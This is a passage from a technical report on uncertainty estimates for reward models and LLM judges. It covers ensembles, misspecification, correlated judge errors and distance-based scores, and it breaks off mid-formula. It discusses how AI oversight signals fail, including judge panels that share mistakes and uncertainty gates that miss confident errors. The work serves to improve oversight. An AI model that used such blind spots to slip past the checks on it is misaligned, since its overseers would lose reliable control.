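The noise in the images was the same throughout, so the aleatoric estimate should have settled at a constant. In three of the four cases it started high and fell as the training set grew, as in the worked example. The epistemic estimate should fall with more data, but it didn't always. For the ensemble on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.232 to 0.332 when the training set grew from 1% to 2% of the data.

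The two classifiers differed the most. With 1% of the MNIST data, the Laplace approximation gave 44 times as much epistemic uncertainty as the ensemble. Both used the same kind of network on the same task, so the estimate depended heavily on the method used to approximate the distribution over possible networks.

They also reduced the resolution of the images. At 10% of the original resolution, a digit is 3 pixels by 3. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate on MNIST rose from 0.005 to 0.529, but its epistemic estimate reached only 0.012. They had expected a clearer rise in the epistemic estimate, because noisier data make the boundaries between classes harder to learn. This is weaker evidence against the measure, since a 3-by-3 image has lost most of what identifies the digit, and more such images would not restore it.

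A test with simple shapes is closer to the problem of a gate, and neither the ensemble nor the Laplace approximation gave the expected split in both of its cases. Both classifiers learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones. Nearly square rectangles are ambiguous, so they should raise the aleatoric estimate. They did so in the ensemble, but in the Laplace approximation most of the increase was epistemic and the aleatoric estimate barely changed. Irregular polygons, which neither classifier had seen in training, should mainly raise the epistemic estimate. In the Laplace approximation almost only that estimate rose, while in the ensemble both did.

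A further test on synthetic tabular data used deeper trees in random forests and more hidden units in small neural networks. The aleatoric estimates fell considerably while accuracy stayed fairly stable. A developer could therefore change the apparent amount of noise by changing the model's size.

These experiments test the mutual information formula together with the method used to represent the model's beliefs. The ensemble and the Laplace approximation represent belief differently, and either could do it badly, so some of the odd results would probably remain with a better measure. In either case, a gate uses a score that depends on both the formula and the method.

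### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

A small ensemble also limits which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can occur. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that some combinations are impossible with a finite number of members, whatever the members predict. They measure uncertainty in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

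For example, when the aleatoric part is zero, every member must be completely certain, so only the number of members choosing each response can vary. Five members choosing between two responses can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. A five-member ensemble therefore cannot have, say, 0.3 nats of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty, although an infinite ensemble could.

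To find the full boundary, Christensen and colleagues fix the total uncertainty and look for the smallest possible aleatoric part, which leaves the largest possible epistemic part. For two classes, they prove that at least N − 1 of the N members must be completely certain at this minimum. If two members are both unsure, lowering one member's probability for the less likely response by a tiny amount and raising the other's by the same amount leaves the average prediction unchanged, and therefore the total uncertainty too. Because the entropy curve bends downwards, choosing the right member to lower reduces their combined entropy, so the aleatoric part cannot be at its minimum while two members are unsure.

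If that member gives the two responses probabilities s and 1 − s, the aleatoric part is its entropy divided by N:

aleatoric = −[s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s)] / N.

This is largest at s = 0.5, where it equals ln(2)/N, so the forbidden region has no aleatoric values above ln(2)/N, or 0.139 nats for five members. For more than two classes, the authors conjecture that the boundary has the same form, with the unsure member dividing its probability between two classes. Their simulations support this, but they have no general proof. The two-class proof covers a choice between two responses.

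Suppose four members of a five-member ensemble are certain that people prefer A, and the fifth gives A a probability of 0.9. The average probability is 0.98, so the total uncertainty is 0.098 nats. The aleatoric part is the members' average entropy, 0.325/5 = 0.065 nats, which leaves an epistemic part of 0.033 nats. No five-member ensemble with the same total can have more epistemic uncertainty. If all five members predicted 0.98, the total would be the same but the epistemic part would be zero.

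With five members and two responses, the boundary means that the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part whenever the average prediction is above about 0.93 or below about 0.07. For these confident judgments, a gate that compares the two parts to find the source of the uncertainty will always attribute it to noise, even if the training data contained nothing like the pair.

### Ensemble size and network size

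Christensen and colleagues tested the theory with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They trained four sizes of EfficientNet from scratch, ranging from 4 million to 41 million parameters. They estimated uncertainty with either ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. They kept three of the ten classes out of training and measured how well each type of uncertainty separated those classes from the other seven.

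The predictions stayed within the boundary, as they must for two classes and as the conjecture requires for more than two. With larger ensembles, both estimates detected unfamiliar classes better, and the epistemic share of the total grew. The two estimates did not become clearly easier to tell apart.

Part of the growth in epistemic uncertainty is a statistical artifact. Ensemble members drawn at random from a fixed distribution of networks disagree less, on average, than networks across the whole distribution, so the estimate starts too low and rises as members are added. The jackknife removes most of this bias by recalculating the estimate with each member left out in turn and using the change to correct it. After this correction, the average epistemic uncertainty was mostly flat as the ensemble grew, except in ensembles with fewer members than classes.

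Larger networks had the opposite effect on the split. Accuracy and detection of unfamiliar classes improved, but both kinds of uncertainty fell, and the epistemic share dropped to about 20% for the largest networks. The aleatoric estimate was often better at detecting unfamiliar classes, even though the epistemic estimate is the one meant to detect them. The paper attributes part of this to the boundary. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and for confident predictions the boundary forces the epistemic part below the aleatoric part. The paper doesn't claim that this is the only cause, and its experiments can't show how much the boundary contributes, because larger networks may also agree with each other more.

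### A measure of what the next label teaches

Defenders of mutual information can answer that Houlsby and colleagues used it to choose informative labels, not to measure how much a model does not know. Choosing the inputs with the highest total entropy can lead to repeated requests for labels on noisy cases near the boundary between classes, where another label adds little information. Mutual information avoids this by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions.

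The numbers make sense as measures of how much a model would learn from one label, though they look wrong as measures of what it doesn't know. Under the split belief, people are unanimous, so one label reveals which response they all prefer and provides 1 bit. Under the uniform belief, p could be anything, so one label is weak evidence and provides only 0.28 bits. The order reverses with ten labels for the same pair, which provide 1.23 bits about p under the uniform belief and still only 1 bit under the split belief. Mutual information for a single label therefore can't show that the model with the uniform belief has more left to learn.

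*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* similarly distinguishes short-run from long-run learning. In simple models with known answers, mutual information was a rough estimate of how much the model's predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters, which may explain why it works well for choosing which examples to label. In the paper's active-learning experiments, choosing examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, although total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy.

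Even for choosing which pairs to label, a label that is informative about the parameters may not help with the judgment at hand. Young proves that a new observation reduces epistemic uncertainty about a target by the information it gives about the unknown fact, minus the information it would still give if the target's label were already known. The second term can be larger than the first, and the observation then increases the epistemic uncertainty. A gate that requests a label for one pair to settle another should therefore measure how the label affects uncertainty about the second pair.

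Recent work still uses mutual information to choose data. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) extends it to numerical outputs that may cluster around several values. Its proof that mutual information falls to zero with enough data assumes that the model can represent the truth and that training converges to it.

This defence applies to a gate that collects preferences, but not to one that withholds or discounts judgments. After the ten unanimous labels, the low value correctly indicates that an eleventh would add little information. But the value would also be low if a run of misleading labels had made the judgment wrong.

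### Variance in place of entropy

Another response is to change the measure. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, replace entropy with the variance split that Depeweg and colleagues had used, and apply it to each label separately. If Y is 1 when a person prefers A and 0 otherwise, then

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Summing the scores over all labels gives an overall score. With several classes, the separate scores can show which class the model is unsure about, which is useful in tasks such as medical diagnosis. With only two responses, both labels have the same variance, so scoring them separately adds no information.

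Moving a belief without changing its shape doesn't change its variance, so the new measure satisfies A5. It also satisfies A4, which the entropy measures are guaranteed to satisfy only for total uncertainty. It still fails A2. The table gives the epistemic part under both measures, with the variance multiplied by four so that both have a maximum of 1.

| Belief about p | Mutual information (bits) | Scaled variance |
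|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Either 0 or 1, with equal odds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 or 0.6, with equal odds | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.79 or 0.99, with equal odds | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Complete ignorance still gets only a third of the score of the two-way split. The last two rows now score the same, which removes the odd preference for flagging the unanimous verdict, but a gate should distinguish them. If the judge is unsure whether the true rate is 0.4 or 0.6, knowing it could raise the expected share of satisfied people from 50% to 60%. If the judge is unsure whether the rate is 0.79 or 0.99, knowing it would make no difference, because the judge would choose A either way. An uncertainty measure based on the choice itself, as the decision-based approach in *Rethinking* recommends, would give 0.1 for the first case and 0 for the second.

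The change made little difference in experiments. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on one image data set and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could identify images from another.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.895 | 0.882 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.760 | 0.761 |
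| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

When they instead discarded the predictions with the highest total uncertainty, accuracy on the remaining images rose by about the same amount with either measure, even though one satisfies an additional property.

Grünefeld and colleagues applied the variance split to language models. To avoid training an ensemble, they estimated the epistemic part from how strongly the predicted probability responds to small changes in the model's parameters, assuming that the parameters' uncertainties are equal and independent. They tested whether the estimates could separate right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts had the highest average AUROC of the methods tested, at only 0.63. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the sum performed close to chance. The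 approximation may partly explain these results, so they aren't a clean test of variance, but they give no evidence that a measure with better formal properties reliably finds wrong answers.

Variance can also miss disagreement that mutual information detects. Guilhoto and colleagues point out that two hypotheses can predict the same average and the same spread while clustering their predictions around different values. This could happen in a reward model that predicts a full distribution of scores for each response, but not in a choice between two responses, because a single probability describes that whole prediction.

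### More members

Adding members to the ensemble shrinks the forbidden region. When the average prediction is 0.98 and the total uncertainty is 0.098 nats, the largest possible epistemic part grows with ensemble size as follows.

| Members | Largest possible epistemic part (nats) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.064 |
| 50 | 0.098 |

In an ensemble of 50, one member can be certain of B while the other 49 are certain of A, so all of the total uncertainty can be epistemic. But training 50 separate reward models would take a lot of compute. Christensen and colleagues suggest testing whether combinations that need less compute, such as a small ensemble whose members each use dropout, could come close to a larger ensemble.

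The small ensembles in common use also miss rare disagreement. Suppose that 2% of the networks a training procedure could produce assign probability 1 to B and the rest assign probability 1 to A. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.098 nats. A random ensemble of five has a 90% chance of containing no network that favors B, which makes the estimate exactly zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 0.500 nats. The average over many such ensembles is about 0.049 nats, half the true value, but a gate has only one ensemble, so its estimate will usually be zero.

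Enlarging the ensemble does not fix the failures of A2 and A5, because exact mutual information has them too. Adding members also helps only if some of them would disagree. If misspecification leads every network trained with this procedure to the same wrong verdict, the estimate is zero however many members the ensemble has.

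## Why can an ensemble agree on a wrong judgment?

The members of an ensemble usually share an architecture, a set of features and training data, so they can all make the same mistake. The argument that their agreement is weak evidence has three premises:

1. Disagreement measures the spread among the functions that the model class and the training procedure favour.
2. If none of these functions matches people's preferences, more data concentrates the ensemble on the one that comes closest on the training data.
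3. The gap between that function and people's preferences does not shrink as data accumulates.

If all three hold, epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero while the error stays.

The second premise is a standard result in statistics. "Closest" means having the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities over the training pairs. Maximising the likelihood of the labels achieves this in the long run. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026), for example, fits a straight line to data from a sine wave. As the sample grows from 15 points to 50 and then 250, the range of plausible lines narrows around one that does not follow the wave. According to a review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), more data weakens the influence of a bad prior but generally does not fix a bad model.

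### A reward model whose only input is length

Suppose every pair contains one accurate and one inaccurate response, and 90% of people prefer the accurate one. In the training data, the accurate response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The reward model's only input is which response is longer.

People pick the longer response in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the training pairs. The model's only parameter is the margin it gives to the longer response. Training sets this margin to about 1.05, because σ(1.05) = 0.74.

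Now take a pair in which the longer response is the inaccurate one. Only 10% of people prefer it, but the model predicts 74%. The regret is

0.1 log₂(0.1/0.74) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.26) ≈ 1.32 bits.

If a Bayesian treatment keeps a posterior over the margin, the mutual information after n labels is about 0.72/n bits.

| Training labels | Epistemic (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Regret on this pair (bits) |
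|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 | 0.83 | 1.32 |

An ensemble whose members differ only in their random starting points does even worse. The training loss has a single minimum, so every member ends up with the same margin and the disagreement is zero, even with 100 labels.

The missing knowledge is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. The real noise is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split, but the model's estimate is 0.83 bits. The difference, 0.36 bits, equals the model's average regret over the training pairs.

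An ordinary calibration test would not reveal the problem. On new pairs from the same source, people again prefer the longer response 74% of the time, as predicted. Given length alone, the prediction is correct and the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. But the inaccuracy is in the text, and a judge that checked for it would reverse the verdict. The error shows up only if someone sorts the pairs by accuracy, or if the policy starts to write long, inaccurate responses.

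*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a learning method that keeps the parameters uncertain when the model class fits badly, which standard Bayesian updating does not do. This can help when the predictions visibly fail to match the data, as when a straight line is fitted to a sine wave. In the length example, a belief spread around 74% predicts the labels exactly as well as a belief fixed at 74%, so the fit doesn't show that anything is missing.

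### Bias in networks that could represent the truth

One objection is that real reward models take the whole response as input. A large network can approximate almost any function, so its model class probably includes one close to people's true preferences.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) answer this objection in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. They accept that approximation error, the distance between the truth and the best function the network can represent, vanishes for sufficiently flexible networks. But estimation bias, the systematic difference between that best function and what training produces on average, remains. It comes from limited data and from regularisation, the constraints that stop a network from memorising noise. A network that could learn to detect inaccuracy may still learn to judge by length if length explains most of the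 labels more simply.

They also count three other sources of epistemic uncertainty: the random sample of training examples, the random choices made during training, and any shift in the data between training and use. Standard estimates leave out approximation error and estimation bias because measuring either requires the true probabilities.

They demonstrate the effect with an artificial curve that oscillates quickly and has almost no noise on the left, but is smooth and noisy on the right. An ensemble of small networks smoothed over the oscillations. In that region its aleatoric estimate was too high and its epistemic estimate stayed low, although the predictions were plainly wrong. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance has to account for every miss, whatever its cause:

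learned variance ≈ noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)².

If the noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of 0.26, all of which is counted as noise. Jiménez and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real regression data set.

They recommend checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The lower bound is only a rule of thumb, because ensemble members can also disagree when their average is exactly right. In the length example, the lower bound is zero, which is correct but doesn't help a gate flag the judgment.

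### What an ensemble does capture

The same paper also argues that ensembles miss part of the ordinary variation. Members of a deep ensemble train on the same data and differ only in their random seeds, so their disagreement doesn't show how the predictions would change with a different sample. To measure the full variation, the paper trains 10 networks on each of 20 fresh data sets drawn from the artificial curve. A ten-member ensemble trained on one data set underestimates the resulting spread.

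Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account. They prove that, for a yes-or-no label and a large sample, mutual information is approximately

variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p)) nats,

where p is the true probability. Since the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so does the mutual information. They then estimate it with a bootstrap, which retrains the model on many randomly reweighted versions of the data, and split the estimate into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seeds.

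| Task | Data part as a share of seed part | Ensemble estimate as a share of seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble estimate with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC, 900 images of skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News, 120,000 news articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

So ensembles capture the variation due to seeds well, and that is the larger part in all four tasks. This is compatible with the criticism from Jiménez and colleagues, since both papers find that ensembles miss the variation due to data. The papers differ over how much this matters. The table suggests that it matters most when data is scarce, since the missing part is about 40% of the total with 900 images and about 10% for CIFAR-10.

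Most of the ensemble's disagreement comes from its random seeds, which is a problem for a gate that buys labels when disagreement is high. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. High disagreement on a pair therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a label for it is worth buying.

Their proofs assume that the model class contains the truth, which they admit is doubtful for deep networks. Even when this assumption holds, it holds only relative to the inputs the model receives. The length-only model satisfies it, because 74% is the correct probability given length. The model's 0.72/n bits is an instance of their formula, which correctly measures how precisely the model has estimated the 74%.

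*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a different account of what seed variation means. It studies random-feature models, which are simplified stand-ins for neural networks that pass an input through many fixed random functions and learn only how to weight the results. When such a model has more features than training examples, it can fit the data perfectly, and the paper proves that the average of infinitely many of these models equals one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, so it measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger.

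If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance also has a Bayesian meaning. It is proportional to

r² / (D − N − 1),

where D is the number of features, N is the number of training examples, and r² is the uncertainty that a standard Bayesian method, the Gaussian process, assigns to the input. Even then, the scale depends on the size of the model. With 6 examples, going from 200 features to 400 halves the variance without any new data. With more realistic features, the Bayesian interpretation fails in general, and in the authors' experiments the two quantities differed substantially across the inputs.

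Reward models start from pretrained language models and use a different loss, so the theorem does not cover them directly. If it still holds roughly for them, agreement between members indicates that a larger model of the same kind, trained on the same data, would make the same judgment. That judgment could still be wrong if the larger model also relied on length.

### Larger networks disagree less

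In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger networks disagreed less, even though extra parameters give them more ways to fit the same data. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the width of the networks and the number of training images. On MNIST, wider networks had lower mutual information for the same amount of data. On CIFAR-10, mutual information dropped where the networks were wide and the images few. They had expected a peak there, and called the drop a hole.

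Inside the hole, mutual information was worse than guessing at separating CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC was below 0.5, which means the ensemble tended to be less uncertain about the unfamiliar images. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy did not drop as the networks grew. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on many images, so network size cannot be the whole explanation.

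*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes that averaging inside a large network hides disagreement. The effect is easiest to see with explicit averages. Suppose half of all possible ensemble members predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01. Then suppose we put them into random groups, average the predictions within each group, and treat each group as one member of a larger ensemble.

| Members per group | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
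|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The individual members disagree as much as before, but the group averages all move towards 0.5, and the formula counts the disagreement inside each group as noise.

Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in seven ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN images shrank and the AUROC for detecting them slowly declined. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide layer, which sums the outputs of many units, does similar averaging internally, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles.

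Kirsch looked for hidden ensemble members in a single wide network trained on MNIST by learning ten masks, each of which keeps a different subset of the network's weights. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Similar attempts on large pretrained vision models gave mixed results. Kirsch notes that these findings are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it, and other explanations are possible. The forbidden region that Christensen and colleagues identified in small ensembles also limits epistemic uncertainty when predictions are confident. Theory also predicts that, under certain training conditions, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their random starting points.

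Detection can remain good even when an ensemble disagrees less. When Kirsch widened the MNIST networks, mutual information fell, but the AUROC for detecting images of clothing rose slightly. Mutual information can fall overall and still tend to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, so it can still rank them correctly. A fixed threshold is less reliable, because it depends on the size of the scores. A developer who moves to a larger reward model should expect the old threshold to flag fewer judgments, even if the new model's errors are just as common.

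### Judges that make the same mistakes

One remedy is to use a panel of LLM judges from different developers, since their architectures and training data differ. However, disagreement within the panel will reveal only errors that the judges do not share.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of the excess may be because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, but a panel that agrees on a wrong answer misses the error either way. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did pairs of more accurate models,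 even after the researchers controlled for company and other shared traits.

They also used the strongest model from each provider to judge the others. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity is

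(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracies would reach. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model averaged 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to strong judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

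Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The evidence is correlational, and the study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. The models are also well behind current ones, so the trend is more informative than the exact levels of similarity.

Work from 2026 expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent information as

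n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli finds an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to fewer than 2.6 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses 21 judge configurations to check product labels, arrives at about 2.6 effective votes. Its panel still outperformed every individual judge.

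*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That figure is harder to interpret because even excellent forecasters make correlated errors when an event is unpredictable, since they are all compared with the same outcome.

### How much a different model can catch

Two judges can have correlated errors and still expose many of each other's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both accept the same false claim:

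p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. The second judge therefore objects to about half of the first judge's errors. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers the joint figure to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

The study compared 15 open-weight models on five data sets, using their text answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the text answers, up to 37% of the claims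 that two models both accepted were false.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If a model accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", one of its answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in text answers, depending on the data set. Swapping the order of the responses is a similar check for a judge that compares two of them. But a judge that always prefers the longer response would pass this check, because it would pick the same response in both orders.

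Several studies confirm that disagreement between models catches confident mistakes. *Uncovering Confident Failures* compares how much answers differ between models of similar size with how much they differ within one model. Adding this comparison as a term improved predictions of which answers were correct, especially on tasks with nearly unique answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines cases where a model seems certain because it repeatedly gives the same answer. In these cases, models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) needs only one other model, and measures how low a probability that model assigns to the first one's answer. Sending the cases with the least probable answers to the second model closed much of the performance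 gap between the two.

The length example shows why the choice of the other model matters. Adding a hundred more models that judge only by length leaves the epistemic uncertainty at zero. If we instead add one model that checks accuracy, and it gives the longer response a probability of 10% where the first model gives 74%, the epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.33 bits. However, these studies mostly concern questions with right answers, and disagreement between two judges about a poem may only reflect a difference in taste.

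Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on two models' activations to find the false claims among those both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it had trained on, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unseen data sets. A simpler score based on the probes' confidence reached 0.77 on the familiar kinds of data and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

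## What do distance-based scores measure?

Distance-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Features are the numbers a network computes from an input before producing an output. Unlike ensemble scores, distance-based scores don't rely on disagreement between models, which can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. They need only one pass through one model, so scoring every judgment during policy training takes little computation.

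A large distance means the input has unusual features. Whether the judgment is also likely to be wrong depends on which features the network has learned and how the score measures distance between them.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score treats the training features as a cloud of points with mean μ and covariance C. For an input with features z, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) ].

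Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean in standard deviations, and accounts for correlations between features. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 1, while an input 10 units away along the second has a distance of 10.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies a distance-based score to image classifiers. The method computes a mean for each class and measures an input's distance to the nearest mean. A reward model has no classes, so a developer can instead fit a single mean and covariance to a set of reference responses.

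### A linear head with a posterior

*RewardUQ* includes a score based on a Bayesian linear head. A pretrained language model turns a prompt and response into features z, and the reward is θᵀz. Training changes only the weights θ. The method starts from a Gaussian prior on θ and approximates the posterior with another Gaussian, whose covariance is the inverse of

H = τI + ∑ᵢ wᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, and dᵢ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. The constant τ sets the strength of the prior. The weight wᵢ equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability for the pair, so it is largest when the model is undecided. The uncertainty of a response's reward is then

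u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

When comparing two responses, z should be the difference between their features. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in every dᵢ, so training never reduces the uncertainty along it. If u were computed for a single response, that feature would inflate it, just as offsets inflate the spread of an ensemble's raw scores.

*RewardUQ* leaves out the weights wᵢ. They depend on θ, so a developer who keeps collecting labels would have to recompute the whole sum after every update.

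Suppose there are two features, a response's length and its use of tables. In each of 99 training pairs, the responses differ only in length, by one unit. With τ = 1 and no weights, H is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. A new pair that differs only in length, by one unit, has u = √(1/100) = 0.1, while a pair that differs only in tables, by one unit, has u = 1.

The linear head is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. With n training pairs and a weak prior, the unweighted H is roughly n times the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ. For a new pair, u is therefore roughly the Mahalanobis distance from "no difference", divided by √n. So u ranks pairs in much the same order as that distance, but its values shrink as the data set grows.

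### Reversing every label

If someone reverses every label, making each rejected response the preferred one, each dᵢ changes sign. But (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ, so the unweighted H and every u stay the same. The fitted θ changes sign, which reverses every verdict. A reward model that judged about 90% of pairs correctly before now judges about 10% correctly, yet a gate based on u would accept and withhold the same pairs. Replacing the labels with coin flips would not change u either, because with fixed features the unweighted H does not depend on the labels.

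The weighted H depends on the labels only through the fitted predictions. The table gives u for a new pair whose responses differ by one unit of length, after training on the same 99 pairs with different labels.

| Labels on the 99 pairs | Predicted preference for the longer response | u without weights | u with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer the longer response | 97% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| All prefer the shorter response | 3% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
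| 50 prefer the longer, 49 the shorter | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Reversing all the labels turns p into 1 − p, which leaves p(1 − p) unchanged. Contradictory labels, however, lower the score, which is correct because u measures uncertainty about the margin. Unanimous labels do not determine the size of a large margin precisely, since margins of 3 and 4 predict almost the same preference (95% and 98%). An even split shows clearly that the margin is close to zero.

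The two-feature example also shows why u cannot identify errors. Suppose all 99 labels favour the longer response. For a new pair that differs only in length, the unweighted u is 0.1 whether the longer response is accurate or full of mistakes, because accuracy is not a feature. If the longer response also contains a table, u rises to 1.0. The model still gives that response a 97% chance of being preferred, because it has learned nothing about tables. If people don't care about tables, adding one makes the judgment no less reliable. A gate that withholds judgments with u above 0.5 could therefore pass a wrong judgment about the first pair and withhold a correct one about the second.

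### A Gaussian process on top of a network

Xu and colleagues' router uses a more elaborate score, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit how far a network's hidden layers can distort distances, and it replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process.

Spectral normalisation addresses feature collapse, in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same features. Many networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Suppose that, for any two inputs to a block, the corrections differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) show in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that after L blocks, the distance between two inputs' features is between (1 − α)ᴸ and (1 + α)ᴸ times the original distance. With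 α = 0.1 and 32 blocks, the distance can shrink to 0.03 times its original value or grow to 21 times, so even this tight limit allows a lot of distortion.

Implementations are looser than the theorem requires. *probly* (2026), which covers many methods for uncertainty-aware machine learning, limits the stretching factor of the weights to 6, which does not guarantee the theorem's condition. Xu and colleagues normalise only the linear output layer in the transformer blocks. Liu and colleagues themselves consider it impossible in practice to preserve distances strictly, because networks usually compress their inputs. They also consider it probably undesirable, because it would push each layer towards copying its input.

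The output layer starts from the network's features h for a pair of responses and computes

φ(h) = √(2s²/D) · cos(Wh + b).

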